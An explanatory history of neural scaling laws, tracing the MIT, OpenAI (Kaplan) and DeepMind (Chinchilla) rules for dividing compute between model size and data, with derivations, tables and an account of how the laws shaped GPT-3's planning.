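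In a harder test, the researchers extrapolated from networks up to a sixteenth of full size, trained on at most an eighth of the data, to predict the error of all the larger combinations of network and dataset size. The predictions were off by an average of 4.5% for ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, and 0.5% for WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia. The method failed when the small networks did barely better than guessing, because their errors then gave almost no information about how quickly error falls with scale.

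Rosenfeld and colleagues also showed how to derive an allocation rule from the formula. For a fixed number of passes through the data, compute is proportional to N × D, so reaching a given error with the least compute means minimising that product. This requires keeping D^α in proportion to N^β. With their constants for WikiText-103 (α = 0.74, β = 0.56), a model ten times larger needs 5.7 times the data. They offered this rule as one example of how the formula could be used, and didn't test it.

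### OpenAI's measurements

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The largest was about 37 times the size of MIT's largest text network. Their dataset, WebText2, held 22.9 billion tokens of text from 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Jared Kaplan was both a physicist at Johns Hopkins University and a researcher at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, guided the project.

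"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" left embeddings out of N, its parameter count. Embeddings are tables that turn each token and its position into numbers. Networks with different numbers of layers fell on different curves when N included the embeddings, but nearly all fell on one curve when it didn't.

They measured three separate laws, each for the case where the other two quantities don't hold the model back:

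| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Growth that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | −0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Tokens (D) | −0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute (C) | −0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

To find the law for parameters, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on the whole dataset until the models had almost stopped improving. For the data law, they trained a network of about 700 million parameters on smaller and smaller portions of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer fell. For the compute law, they found the lowest loss that any of their models could reach with a given amount of compute. The evidence spans eight orders of magnitude for compute and six for parameters, but little more than two for data. None of the three laws includes a floor below which the loss cannot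 fall. Kaplan and colleagues knew that one must exist, but they saw no sign of it in the range they tested.

OpenAI's researchers also tried other curves, including logarithms, and found that power laws fitted clearly better. They tested a wide enough range of sizes to tell power laws from logarithms, which earlier researchers had found easy to confuse.

When OpenAI's researchers held N fixed and varied the network's shape, such as the number and width of its layers, the loss changed by a few percent at most. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, the recurrent networks in Baidu's word models, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. This supports Amodei's later doubt about Baidu's claim that different designs share a slope.

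### One formula for model size and data

A model with too little data starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. To describe this, Kaplan and colleagues combined two of their laws:

L(N, D) = [ (N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D ]^α_D

Here α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103 are the exponents without their minus signs, and N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³ are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to the law for parameters, and with unlimited model size, it reduces to the law for data.

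For a model with a billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.37, against 2.32 with unlimited text. With only 2.2 billion tokens, the loss is 2.62. A model ten times larger would reach only 2.55 on the same 2.2 billion tokens, but 1.95 with unlimited text. To keep the penalty for overfitting small and constant, the amount of data must grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters, so a model eight times larger needs roughly five times the data.

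This formula serves much the same purpose as MIT's with fewer constants, but it includes no minimum loss and does not cover models that do little better than guessing. It fitted well except on the smallest subset of the data, about 20 million tokens.

### Batch size

A network learns in steps. At each step it processes a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters once. Larger batches mean fewer steps, which is useful because many processors can share a batch while the steps must follow one another. But beyond a certain size, extra text in the batch hardly helps. Some of the same researchers had studied this limit in 2018 and described it with the formula

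(S/S_min − 1) · (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, where E_min is the fewest tokens a run can process to reach a given loss and S_min is the fewest steps it can take to reach that loss. A run at that batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of tokens, which is a reasonable compromise between time and compute.

For language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size depends on the loss and not directly on model size. It is about 2 × 10⁸ / L^4.8 tokens, so it doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. For their best models, it reached one to two million tokens. They trained most of their models with batches of about half a million tokens, which wasted compute while the loss was still high. Correcting for this waste changed the compute exponent from −0.057 to −0.050.

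### Deriving the Kaplan rule

The allocation rule starts from a formula for a model that has plenty of data but stops training after S steps (counted as if the batches were very large):

L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S

The first term is the loss the model would reach if it trained for ever. The second is the penalty for stopping early, with α_S = 0.76. Compute is C = 6 × N × B × S, where B is the batch size in tokens. With C fixed, a model that is 1% larger gets 1% fewer steps. This lowers the first term by about α_N percent and raises the second by about α_S percent. At the best model size the two changes cancel:

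α_N × (first term) = α_S × (second term)

The penalty for stopping early should therefore be α_N/α_S, or about a tenth, of the first term. A laboratory should stop training while the loss is still 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that researchers usually trained until the gap was about 2%. Stopping at 10% instead achieves the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger, 7.7 times fewer steps and 65% less compute.

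Along this best path, both terms shrink in proportion to the total loss. N therefore grows as L^(−1/α_N), S as L^(−1/α_S) and B as L^(−1/α_B), where α_B = 0.21 comes from the law for batch size. The three exponents are about −13.2, −1.3 and −4.8, so compute, their product, grows as L^−19.2. Dividing each exponent by 19.2 shows how much of the growth in compute goes to each: 0.68 to the model, 0.25 to the batch and 0.07 to the number of steps. When Kaplan and colleagues instead looked for the best model size at each budget in their own training runs, they got 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03. The Kaplan rule uses these measured values, with batch and steps combined into data:

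N ∝ C^0.73  and  D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the compute, the model grows by a factor of 10^0.73, or about 5.4, and the number of training tokens grows by a factor of 10^0.27, or about 1.9. Nearly all the extra tokens go into larger batches. The number of steps rises by only 7%, so with enough processors the bigger run takes only a little longer.

Kaplan and colleagues also gave the constants needed to turn the proportions into actual sizes. They counted compute in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations:

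| Minimum compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 15 |
| 10 | 7.0 billion | 37 billion | 5.3 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 201 billion | 129 billion | 0.6 |

Only the first row is close to anything OpenAI had trained. The others are extrapolations, and the falling ratio in the last column follows entirely from the two exponents. A model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute, so a small mistake in using the rule adds little compute. This also makes the exponent hard to measure, because models well away from the best size do almost as well.

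Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold forever. Under the rule, data grow so slowly with compute that the loss can fall no faster than C^−0.03 according to the data law, while the compute law predicts C^−0.05. The two curves cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these values could be ten times higher or lower. At least one law must fail by that point. They conjectured that the crossing might mark where a model has learned everything that text can reliably teach, at a loss of about 1.7.

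### What was new, and who got credit

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" added a law relating loss to compute. Baidu had none, and the MIT group had only a formula from which someone could work out the compute needed to reach a given error. The paper also added a law for training steps, combined it with the critical batch size, and found that a model's shape hardly matters. Its experiments were larger than either group's. Someone buying computers could now use the paper to work out a model size, a batch size and an expected loss for a given budget.

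OpenAI's 2020 paper supported its rule for allocating compute with a derivation and a measured exponent that roughly agreed. Komatsuzaki had proposed an allocation rule seven months earlier, but his was a rule of thumb based on three models. Baidu had already found the power law in data, and the idea of one formula for model size and data had appeared in print four months before OpenAI's paper.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They called the Baidu papers of 2017 and 2019 "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", noted parallels with Komatsuzaki's work on allocation, and described the MIT formula as similar to their own. They added in a footnote that the MIT paper had appeared after they completed their work. The footnote gives no date, but if it is accurate, OpenAI had its main results by about September 2019.

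Rosenfeld (2021) gave a different order in his doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, writing that OpenAI had followed his group's work with "very similar results" for language and had confirmed them at a much larger scale. Both accounts can be true, because he was describing the order of publication and OpenAI was describing the order of discovery. His claim is fair for the joint formula but too broad for OpenAI's paper as a whole, because his group had not measured a compute law or tested an allocation rule.

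Later researchers have tended to simplify this history. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) mentions Baidu's early evidence, then credits Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic power laws for parameters, data and compute in language modelling, and with proposing allocation rules. The credit is right for compute but too generous for the rest.

### Why Baidu and OpenAI disagreed about data

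Kaplan and colleagues pointed out one apparent conflict with Baidu. In Baidu's experiments, data had to grow faster than the model, while in OpenAI's they could grow more slowly. The gap is wide, and OpenAI's paper itself contains two different answers:

| Question | Relation | Extra data for ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does best on a fixed dataset? (Baidu, word models) | D ∝ N^1.45 | 28 times |
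| How much data keeps overfitting small? (OpenAI) | D ∝ N^0.74 | 5.5 times |
| How should a compute budget be divided? (Kaplan rule) | D ∝ N^0.37 | 2.3 times |

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found a best model size for each dataset, ignoring the compute needed for training. They had removed the usual safeguards against overfitting, so a model could be too large for its dataset. OpenAI's team kept such safeguards. They stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In their combined formula, a larger model always does better on the same data, if only slightly, so no finite size is best.

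The 0.74 exponent describes how fast the data must grow with model size to keep a model within a small margin of what it could do with unlimited text. The Kaplan rule instead assumes fresh text at every step and a limit on compute, so training on more tokens leaves less compute for extra parameters. Training under this rule stops long before the model has learned all it can.

So the exponents 1.45 and 0.37 do not contradict each other, because they are answers to different questions. The two groups' findings may still disagree, since one group used LSTMs and the other transformers, and neither repeated the other's experiment. Komatsuzaki's rule and the Kaplan rule do conflict, because both are about how best to use a given amount of compute. Komatsuzaki recommended ten times the data for a model ten times larger.

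### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020, much of the same team tested whether the laws held outside language. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict images one colour value at a time, compressed video one code at a time, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems one character at a time. They also trained models on pictures paired with captions. In each case, the loss followed a power law plus a constant:

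L = L_∞ + (C₀/C)^α

| Material | Floor (L_∞) | Compute exponent | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none found | −0.048 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| Video | 0.95 | −0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder than in training | 0.14 | −0.17 | 0.69 |

Unlike with the language laws, the researchers could estimate a minimum loss for each of these laws. They interpreted this minimum as the randomness in the data, which no model can remove. On 8 × 8-pixel images, models with about a billion parameters came close to the minimum.

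Henighan and colleagues further trained their models of 32 × 32 images to name the object in a picture. The error in naming objects kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even where the loss on predicting images had nearly levelled off. This was better evidence for the scaling hypothesis than loss alone, since it connected size to a useful skill. The mathematics results were less encouraging, because on problems harder than any in training, larger models did better only to the extent that they also did better on the training problems. Two models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems.

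The last column of the table surprised the researchers most, because the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate, roughly C^0.7, for such different kinds of data. They took this as confirmation that most extra compute should go into larger models. But they had used much the same method to choose the best sizes each time, so a bias in that method could have produced the similar exponents. They also had not corrected for batch size, although the 2020 language paper had.

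They had no explanation for the regularity, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still treats why loss follows a power law as an open question. They returned to the crossing lines and found the same conflict between the compute and data laws in their image models. Changing the exponent for model size by 5% moved the crossing point a long way. Their best guess was that large models would eventually learn so efficiently from one pass through the data that the data law would take over. In that case, they wrote, the best balance between model size and data might change.

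## Was OpenAI already using the laws, and did they shape GPT-3?

OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, four months later. It had almost certainly started work on GPT-3 before the laws were public, because four months is very little time to plan, train and test a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. GPT-3's makers said in 2020 that they had used the laws in planning it. But the Kaplan rule, with its published constants, gives a model about two and a half times as large, so the size they chose is harder to explain.

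### OpenAI's record from 2016 to 2020

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Dario Amodei joins OpenAI | Colleagues' recollection |
| 2017 to mid-2018 | Amodei writes a memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" | His recollection in 2026 |
| May 2018 | OpenAI publishes "AI and Compute" | Blog post |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 | Paper |
| October 2018 | OpenAI's collection of links for the WebText2 dataset ends | Scaling-law paper |
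| December 2018 | OpenAI publishes its paper on the gradient noise scale | Paper |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 | Paper |
| After February 2019 | One group measures the scaling laws while another starts on GPT-3 | Recollection in 2020 |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment in OpenAI | Announcement |
| About September 2019 | The scaling-law work is complete | Footnote in the paper |
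| January 2020 | OpenAI publishes the scaling laws | Paper |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | Paper |

The early entries are about the scaling hypothesis, which Amodei held before he had a formula for language models. He told Patel in 2023 that he met Ilya Sutskever just before OpenAI started, and that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was, "The models, they just want to learn." He said Sutskever helped persuade him that the pattern he had seen at Baidu was general.

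Amodei later set out this view in the "Big Blob" memo, which he described in February 2026 in another interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. The memo argued that clever new methods matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. Amodei thinks he listed seven:

1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
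4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
6. and 7. two conditions to do with keeping the arithmetic stable, so that training doesn't run into trouble

He says the memo covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing, rather than language models in particular. A colleague could have learned from it what to increase, but not how much improvement to expect or how to divide a budget. The list, as he remembers it, didn't include the number of parameters, which would become the main thing to increase under the Kaplan rule.

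The date of the memo is uncertain. Amodei says he has held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the memo, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He also says that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes a similar argument, followed "a couple years later". Sutton published it in March 2019, which suggests that the memo dates from 2017. Amodei says Alec Radford was working on GPT-1 that year, so by "come out" he may mean that the model had just appeared inside OpenAI. The middle of 2018 fits his words slightly better, because he mentions 2017 only as the year he formed the hypothesis and dates the memo by GPT-1. In either case, he wrote it at least a year and a half before OpenAI published a scaling law.

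In May 2018, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez reported in "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They did not relate this growth in compute to how well the models performed.

### The first formula for planning

Seven months later, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gave OpenAI an empirical rule for planning training runs. Sam McCandlish did the work as an OpenAI Fellow, and he and Jared Kaplan later led the scaling-law project.

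Their subject was the limit on useful batch size that later became part of the Kaplan rule. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. With a small batch the estimate is mostly noise, while with a very large one it barely changes if the batch doubles. The crossover comes near the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

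Here G is the true gradient, |G| is its length, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. A step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the greatest possible progress. A batch equal to the noise scale makes half of that progress, a batch a tenth of the noise scale makes 9%, and a batch ten times the noise scale makes 91%.

McCandlish and colleagues tested this on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. Useful batch sizes ranged from tens of thousands of pictures for ImageNet to millions of game steps for Dota. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. They also found that the noise scale rises as the loss falls, and the Kaplan rule's law for batch size is based on this pattern.

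So by the end of 2018, the three researchers were already measuring a simple quantity across many tasks and using it to plan training. This doesn't show that they had the scaling laws. The published experiments used to find those laws were run on WebText2, which includes links from as late as October 2018, so they can't have started before then.

Most participants date the discovery to 2019. Kaplan (2025), in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, recalled that the team was looking at trends across many orders of magnitude "already back in 2019". Amodei told Patel that he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" and gave even odds that it would lead to extremely capable AI. This seems to contradict his account of forming the same view between 2014 and 2017, but they could both be true if he believed in scale by 2017 and saw the fitted curves for language models in 2019.

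### Why a safety team measured the curves

Several of these researchers later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and they discussed why they had done the work in *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation the company released. One founder said the scaling research "was done as part of the safety team" that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team wanted to forecast AI trends so that other people would take both the team and the problem of safety seriously. Another founder agreed.

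A founder also said "the whole reason" for scaling the models up was that the team wanted to use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and the existing models weren't capable enough for it. That account is hard to reconcile with the forecasting motive unless the two reasons applied to different parts of the work, with forecasting explaining the curves and human feedback explaining the wish for a larger model.

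Kaplan describes his motive as a physicist's curiosity. He had heard that big data was important, and asked how big the data should be and how much it helped. He had also heard that larger models did better, and asked how much better. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked whether they were sure it wasn't a power law.

The founders have an interest in telling the story this way, because they run a company that presents itself as unusually concerned with safety. But some evidence dates from the time. "AI and Compute" shows Amodei working on forecasts in the spring of 2018. Kaplan and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, a safety researcher at OpenAI, in their acknowledgements, along with Ajeya Cotra, who was then working on a long forecast of when AI would transform the economy. This supports the claim that people concerned with safety and forecasting followed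 the work closely. It is weaker evidence that forecasting was the reason for starting it.

Before GPT-3's training began, Amodei's safety team reportedly feared that the model might reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their fears reportedly delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. Both claims come from one second-hand report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of reporting by the technology news site The Information.

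If that delay came before the July 2019 announcement, people at OpenAI were discussing GPT-3, or something like it, by that spring. It would also mean that some of them took continued scaling very seriously, since nobody would fear such an outcome from a model they expected to disappoint. But the report appeared about seven years later, and the delay may have been to the payment rather than the announcement, so the report alone is too weak to date the plan.

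### What GPT-3's makers said in 2020

The best witness is Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, who also helped write the software for the scaling-law experiments. He gave a talk in August 2020, three months after the paper appeared and before Anthropic existed. His memory was fresh, and he had less reason than Anthropic's founders would have later to make the planning sound far-sighted.

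In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020) began with GPT-2, which could attempt tasks such as translation and summarising without special training. It did them badly, and one baseline for its summaries was three sentences picked at random from the article. But its scores rose with model size. Brown called this trend a rough prediction, made without much evidence, that larger models would do better.

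Brown said that after GPT-2, as he and others were starting on GPT-3, "a different group" with many physicists in it was putting together the scaling laws. He called their predictions "incredibly detailed". He compared the laws to an economist's production function, a formula that gives a factory's output from its inputs, with parameters, data and compute as the inputs and loss as the output. He described himself as an "end consumer" of this work and said that many of its plots "kind of informed how we ended up doing GPT-3".

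He then listed three predictions that GPT-3 was meant to test:

- Loss keeps falling as models and compute grow.
- Larger models learn more from the text in front of them.
- A lower loss brings better results on useful tasks.

The first two predictions came from the scaling-law group. Kaplan and colleagues had plotted the loss at each position in a passage and found that models predicted text better further into the passage, and that larger models improved faster. Brown connected this to GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which became the main subject of the GPT-3 paper. The third prediction came from GPT-2, because the scaling-law group had not tested its models on useful tasks.

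According to Brown, the evidence for these predictions persuaded OpenAI to pay for about 100 times more compute. A moment later he corrected this to about 1,000 times the compute and 100 times the model size. The GPT-3 paper fits his first estimate better, since it gives tens of petaflop-days for GPT-2 and 3,640 for GPT-3.

Brown put the chance that the loss would stay on the curve at about 60%, and said the physicists were more optimistic because they trusted "the law of straight lines". This is good evidence that OpenAI used the laws before it knew whether they would hold at GPT-3's scale. The laws strengthened the case for paying for a larger GPT, but they didn't give OpenAI the idea, since work on GPT-3 was beginning as the other group measured the curves. Kaplan claimed about as much when he told Murphy (2023), in *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan*, that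 his work had "helped inspire GPT-3".

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), supports Brown's account. Its list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with the initial prediction that a giant language model would keep improving, and with applying scaling laws to "help predict and guide model and data scaling decisions". An allocation rule covers those same two decisions, how large to make the model and how much data to train it on, and the team wrote the list within months of making them.

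They also write that, on the basis of the scaling-law analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". Their figures for other laboratories' models show how large the change was:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter | Petaflop-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large (Facebook) | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 5,600 | 49 |
| T5-11B (Google) | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 91 | 382 |
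| GPT-3, 2.7-billion version | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 113 | 55 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3,640 |

RoBERTa-Large and the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took nearly the same compute to train, but the GPT-3 model has over seven times as many parameters. The comparison is imperfect because RoBERTa and T5 learned by filling in missing words and were meant to be trained further for each task.

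Brown and colleagues also used the earlier measurements for smaller decisions. They monitored the gradient noise scale during training to help choose the batch size, which reached 3.2 million tokens for the largest model. Because Kaplan's group had found that a network's shape hardly affects the loss, they could choose the number and width of GPT-3's layers to suit the hardware.

GPT-3's loss was close to the predicted curve. Brown and colleagues reported that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations, though they thought there might be a slight bend. The laws helped much less in predicting what the model could do. Amodei told Patel that, when he worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, it was very hard to say when a model would learn arithmetic or programming, even though its loss was predictable.

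### When GPT-3's training began

The laws could have guided GPT-3's size only if OpenAI had them before the main training run. Brown and colleagues don't say when that run started, but other details in their paper narrow down the date.

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team used 41 monthly collections from 2016 to 2019. Even if they had started with January 2016 and skipped no months, the last would be May 2019, so they can't have finished gathering the text before then. Brown also remembers working on GPT-3 "as T5 came out", and Google published T5 in October 2019.

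The team used headlines from early 2020 to test whether people could tell GPT-3's news stories from real ones, so the model must have been ready some time before the paper appeared in late May. The team trained it on part of a cluster of Nvidia V100 processors that Microsoft provided.

GPT-3's main training run could have started at any time from the autumn of 2019 to the first months of 2020. Training took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, but the team doesn't say how many processors it used. If each V100 processor managed 30 trillion useful operations a second, 1,000 of them would have needed about four months and 10,000 would have needed 12 days.

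Kaplan's group had finished the scaling-law work by about September 2019, if the footnote in its paper is accurate. In that case, the laws were probably available before GPT-3's main training run, and quite possibly before the team chose the model's size. The team had begun preparing for GPT-3 earlier, when the results were less certain.

### GPT-3 against the Kaplan rule

GPT-3's compute and size are both public, so anyone can check them against the rule. With the constants that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the best number of parameters is

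N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73

where C is in petaflop-days. For C = 3,640, C^0.73 is about 398, so N is about 517 billion, or three times the size of GPT-3.

This is too high, because C in the rule is the minimum compute for reaching a given loss, which a laboratory would achieve only with very small batches. The correction for larger ones is

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

GPT-3's batch size B was 3.2 million tokens. The published constants give a critical batch size B_crit of about 13.6 million tokens for a run of this scale. That makes the minimum compute about 2,950 petaflop-days and lowers the best size to about 440 billion parameters. If OpenAI had spent the same compute using the critical batch size, the minimum compute would have been 1,820 petaflop-days and the best size about 310 billion parameters. None of these sizes is close to GPT-3's actual 175 billion.

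A different calculation from the same paper comes much closer. It uses the formula used to derive the rule, which adds a penalty for stopping early, (S_c/S)^α_S, to the loss of a fully trained model, (N_c/N)^α_N. The fitted constants are N_c = 6.5 × 10¹³, α_N = 0.077, S_c = 2,100 and α_S = 0.76. For GPT-3, the fully trained loss would be about 1.58. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of 3.2 million, or about 94,000 steps. These are equivalent to about 18,000 steps with very large batches, which makes the penalty about 0.20.

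The penalty is therefore about 12% of the fully trained loss, close to the formula's optimum of 10%. Solving for the best size at GPT-3's compute gives about 135 billion parameters. The predicted loss is almost the same at 175 billion parameters and about 3% higher at 440 billion.

So OpenAI's paper contains two answers for the best model size, and they differ by more than a factor of three. Kaplan and colleagues compared how quickly the best size grows with compute under each method, and the exponents nearly match, at 0.71 and 0.73. But the sizes themselves differ. At one petaflop-day, the measured rule gives 1.3 billion parameters and the formula gives about 0.6 billion, and the gap widens as the budget grows. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the formula fitted poorly early in training, and the best size is hard to determine precisely by either method.

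Other ways of dividing the same compute give a sense of how much GPT-3's size can prove:

| Way of choosing | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Measured Kaplan rule, no batch correction | 517 billion | 100 billion |
| Measured Kaplan rule, corrected for GPT-3's batch size | 440 billion | 120 billion |
| OpenAI's formula for size and steps | 135 billion | 390 billion |
| Komatsuzaki's 5 tokens per parameter | 102 billion | 510 billion |
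| T5-11B's 91 tokens per parameter | 24 billion | 2,200 billion |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion |

GPT-3 would have been about a seventh of its actual size if OpenAI had kept T5's ratio. It moved far in the direction the laws recommended, but stopped well short of the measured rule. Its size would also have been reasonable for someone who had read only Komatsuzaki's June 2019 paper. The evidence that OpenAI used its own laws therefore comes from what Brown and his colleagues wrote and said, not from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

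Practical limits may explain why OpenAI didn't build a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues had pointed out that a model smaller than the rule recommends is useful because it costs less to run after training. GPT-3 was already too large to fit in one processor's memory, so OpenAI had to split it across processors, both between layers and within them. Brown called the finished model "incredibly expensive and inconvenient". OpenAI also had about 500 billion tokens of text, so it didn't need a larger model to make up for a lack of data.

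OpenAI may also have had an earlier plan for a model of about 200 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues call the largest model "200B" in at least two places in their paper. The measured Kaplan rule gives 201 billion parameters for a round budget of 1,000 petaflop-days, so the label could be left over from a target set by the rule. It could just as easily be a loose rounding of 175 billion. Brown and colleagues did not apply the rule to the seven smaller versions of GPT-3. They trained all seven on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest one because they wanted to compare models that differed in size.

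### How long OpenAI had the laws before publishing

OpenAI probably first used the scaling laws internally to plan GPT-3. If so, it published the laws four to eleven months after it first used them.

The lower figure is fairly firm because the researchers wrote the footnote at the time, and it puts the completed work at about September 2019, four months before publication. But "completed" is a loose word, and they may have kept revising the paper while GPT-3's planners used the plots. The upper figure depends on the memories of Brown and Anthropic's founders, who recall that the scaling laws came after GPT-2 in February 2019. Six to nine months is a reasonable guess within this range, since the group would have needed time to train its models before anyone could plan with the results. An internal plot or budget request from early 2019 could lengthen the estimate.

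This is shorter than the two or three years that Baidu's researchers apparently spent on their broader result. Part of the time must have gone into ordinary checking and writing. According to 凤凰网, Amodei also pressed for reviews of whether research might be dangerous to share, and made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while the company still encouraged openness. This caution could have slowed publication, but the report doesn't connect it to the scaling laws.

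January 2020 was a strange time for OpenAI to publish the laws if it wanted to keep them as an advantage. GPT-3 was still in training or had only recently finished, and competitors could read the allocation rule and the constants four months before they saw the model OpenAI had used them to plan.

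## What did DeepMind correct in 2022, and why did the two rules disagree?

Under OpenAI's Kaplan rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022, DeepMind concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), then built Chinchilla, a language model that beat a DeepMind model four times its size. Later experiments have supported the new rule, but they have also shown that DeepMind was mostly wrong about why OpenAI's rule had failed and that DeepMind's paper contained a mistake.

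### Three methods

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to estimate, in three ways, the best model size for a given amount of compute.

For the best-loss method, DeepMind trained each of a range of model sizes four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute and fitted a power law to the model sizes of those runs.

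For the equal-compute method, DeepMind set nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. Within each budget, they trained models of many sizes, using more text for the smaller ones. Plotting loss against model size gives a valley for each budget, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget.

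For the formula method, they took the final losses of all these runs and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This sum of a floor E, a model term and a data term is at the core of the MIT group's 2019 formula.

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data | Tokens for a model of GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.7 trillion |
| Equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 4.3 trillion |
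| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 12 trillion |
| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.12 trillion |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 itself on 0.3 trillion tokens. The 12 trillion in the third row is about three times what the other DeepMind methods recommend, because of a fitting mistake that was discovered later.

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the equal-compute method on a public collection of web pages and on computer code, and got exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53. They also tested the two rules directly by training two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, the size given by their own analysis, and the other had 4.74 billion, which they took to be the size given by OpenAI's rule. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. But the constants in OpenAI's paper give nearly 8 billion parameters for that budget, so the test, if anything, favored the Kaplan rule.

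The DeepMind group also noticed that the best model size did not exactly follow a power law. When they fitted small, medium and large amounts of compute separately, the fit for the larger amounts gave smaller models than the rest of the data would suggest. They left this for future work and warned that their rule might still overestimate the best model size.

### Deriving the Chinchilla rule

The rule follows from the fitted formula and the cost of training, C ≈ 6 × N × D. As in OpenAI's derivation, the best size is the one at which a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it lost from having less text:

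α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))  and  D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are ½, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. DeepMind's fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, are close enough to equal that model size and data grow at similar rates.

The ratio itself depends on the constants A and B as well. DeepMind's best-loss method puts it at about 20 to 22 tokens per parameter for every model size from 400 million parameters to 10 trillion. Rounding this to D = 20 × N gives the Chinchilla rule, and a very simple way to apply it:

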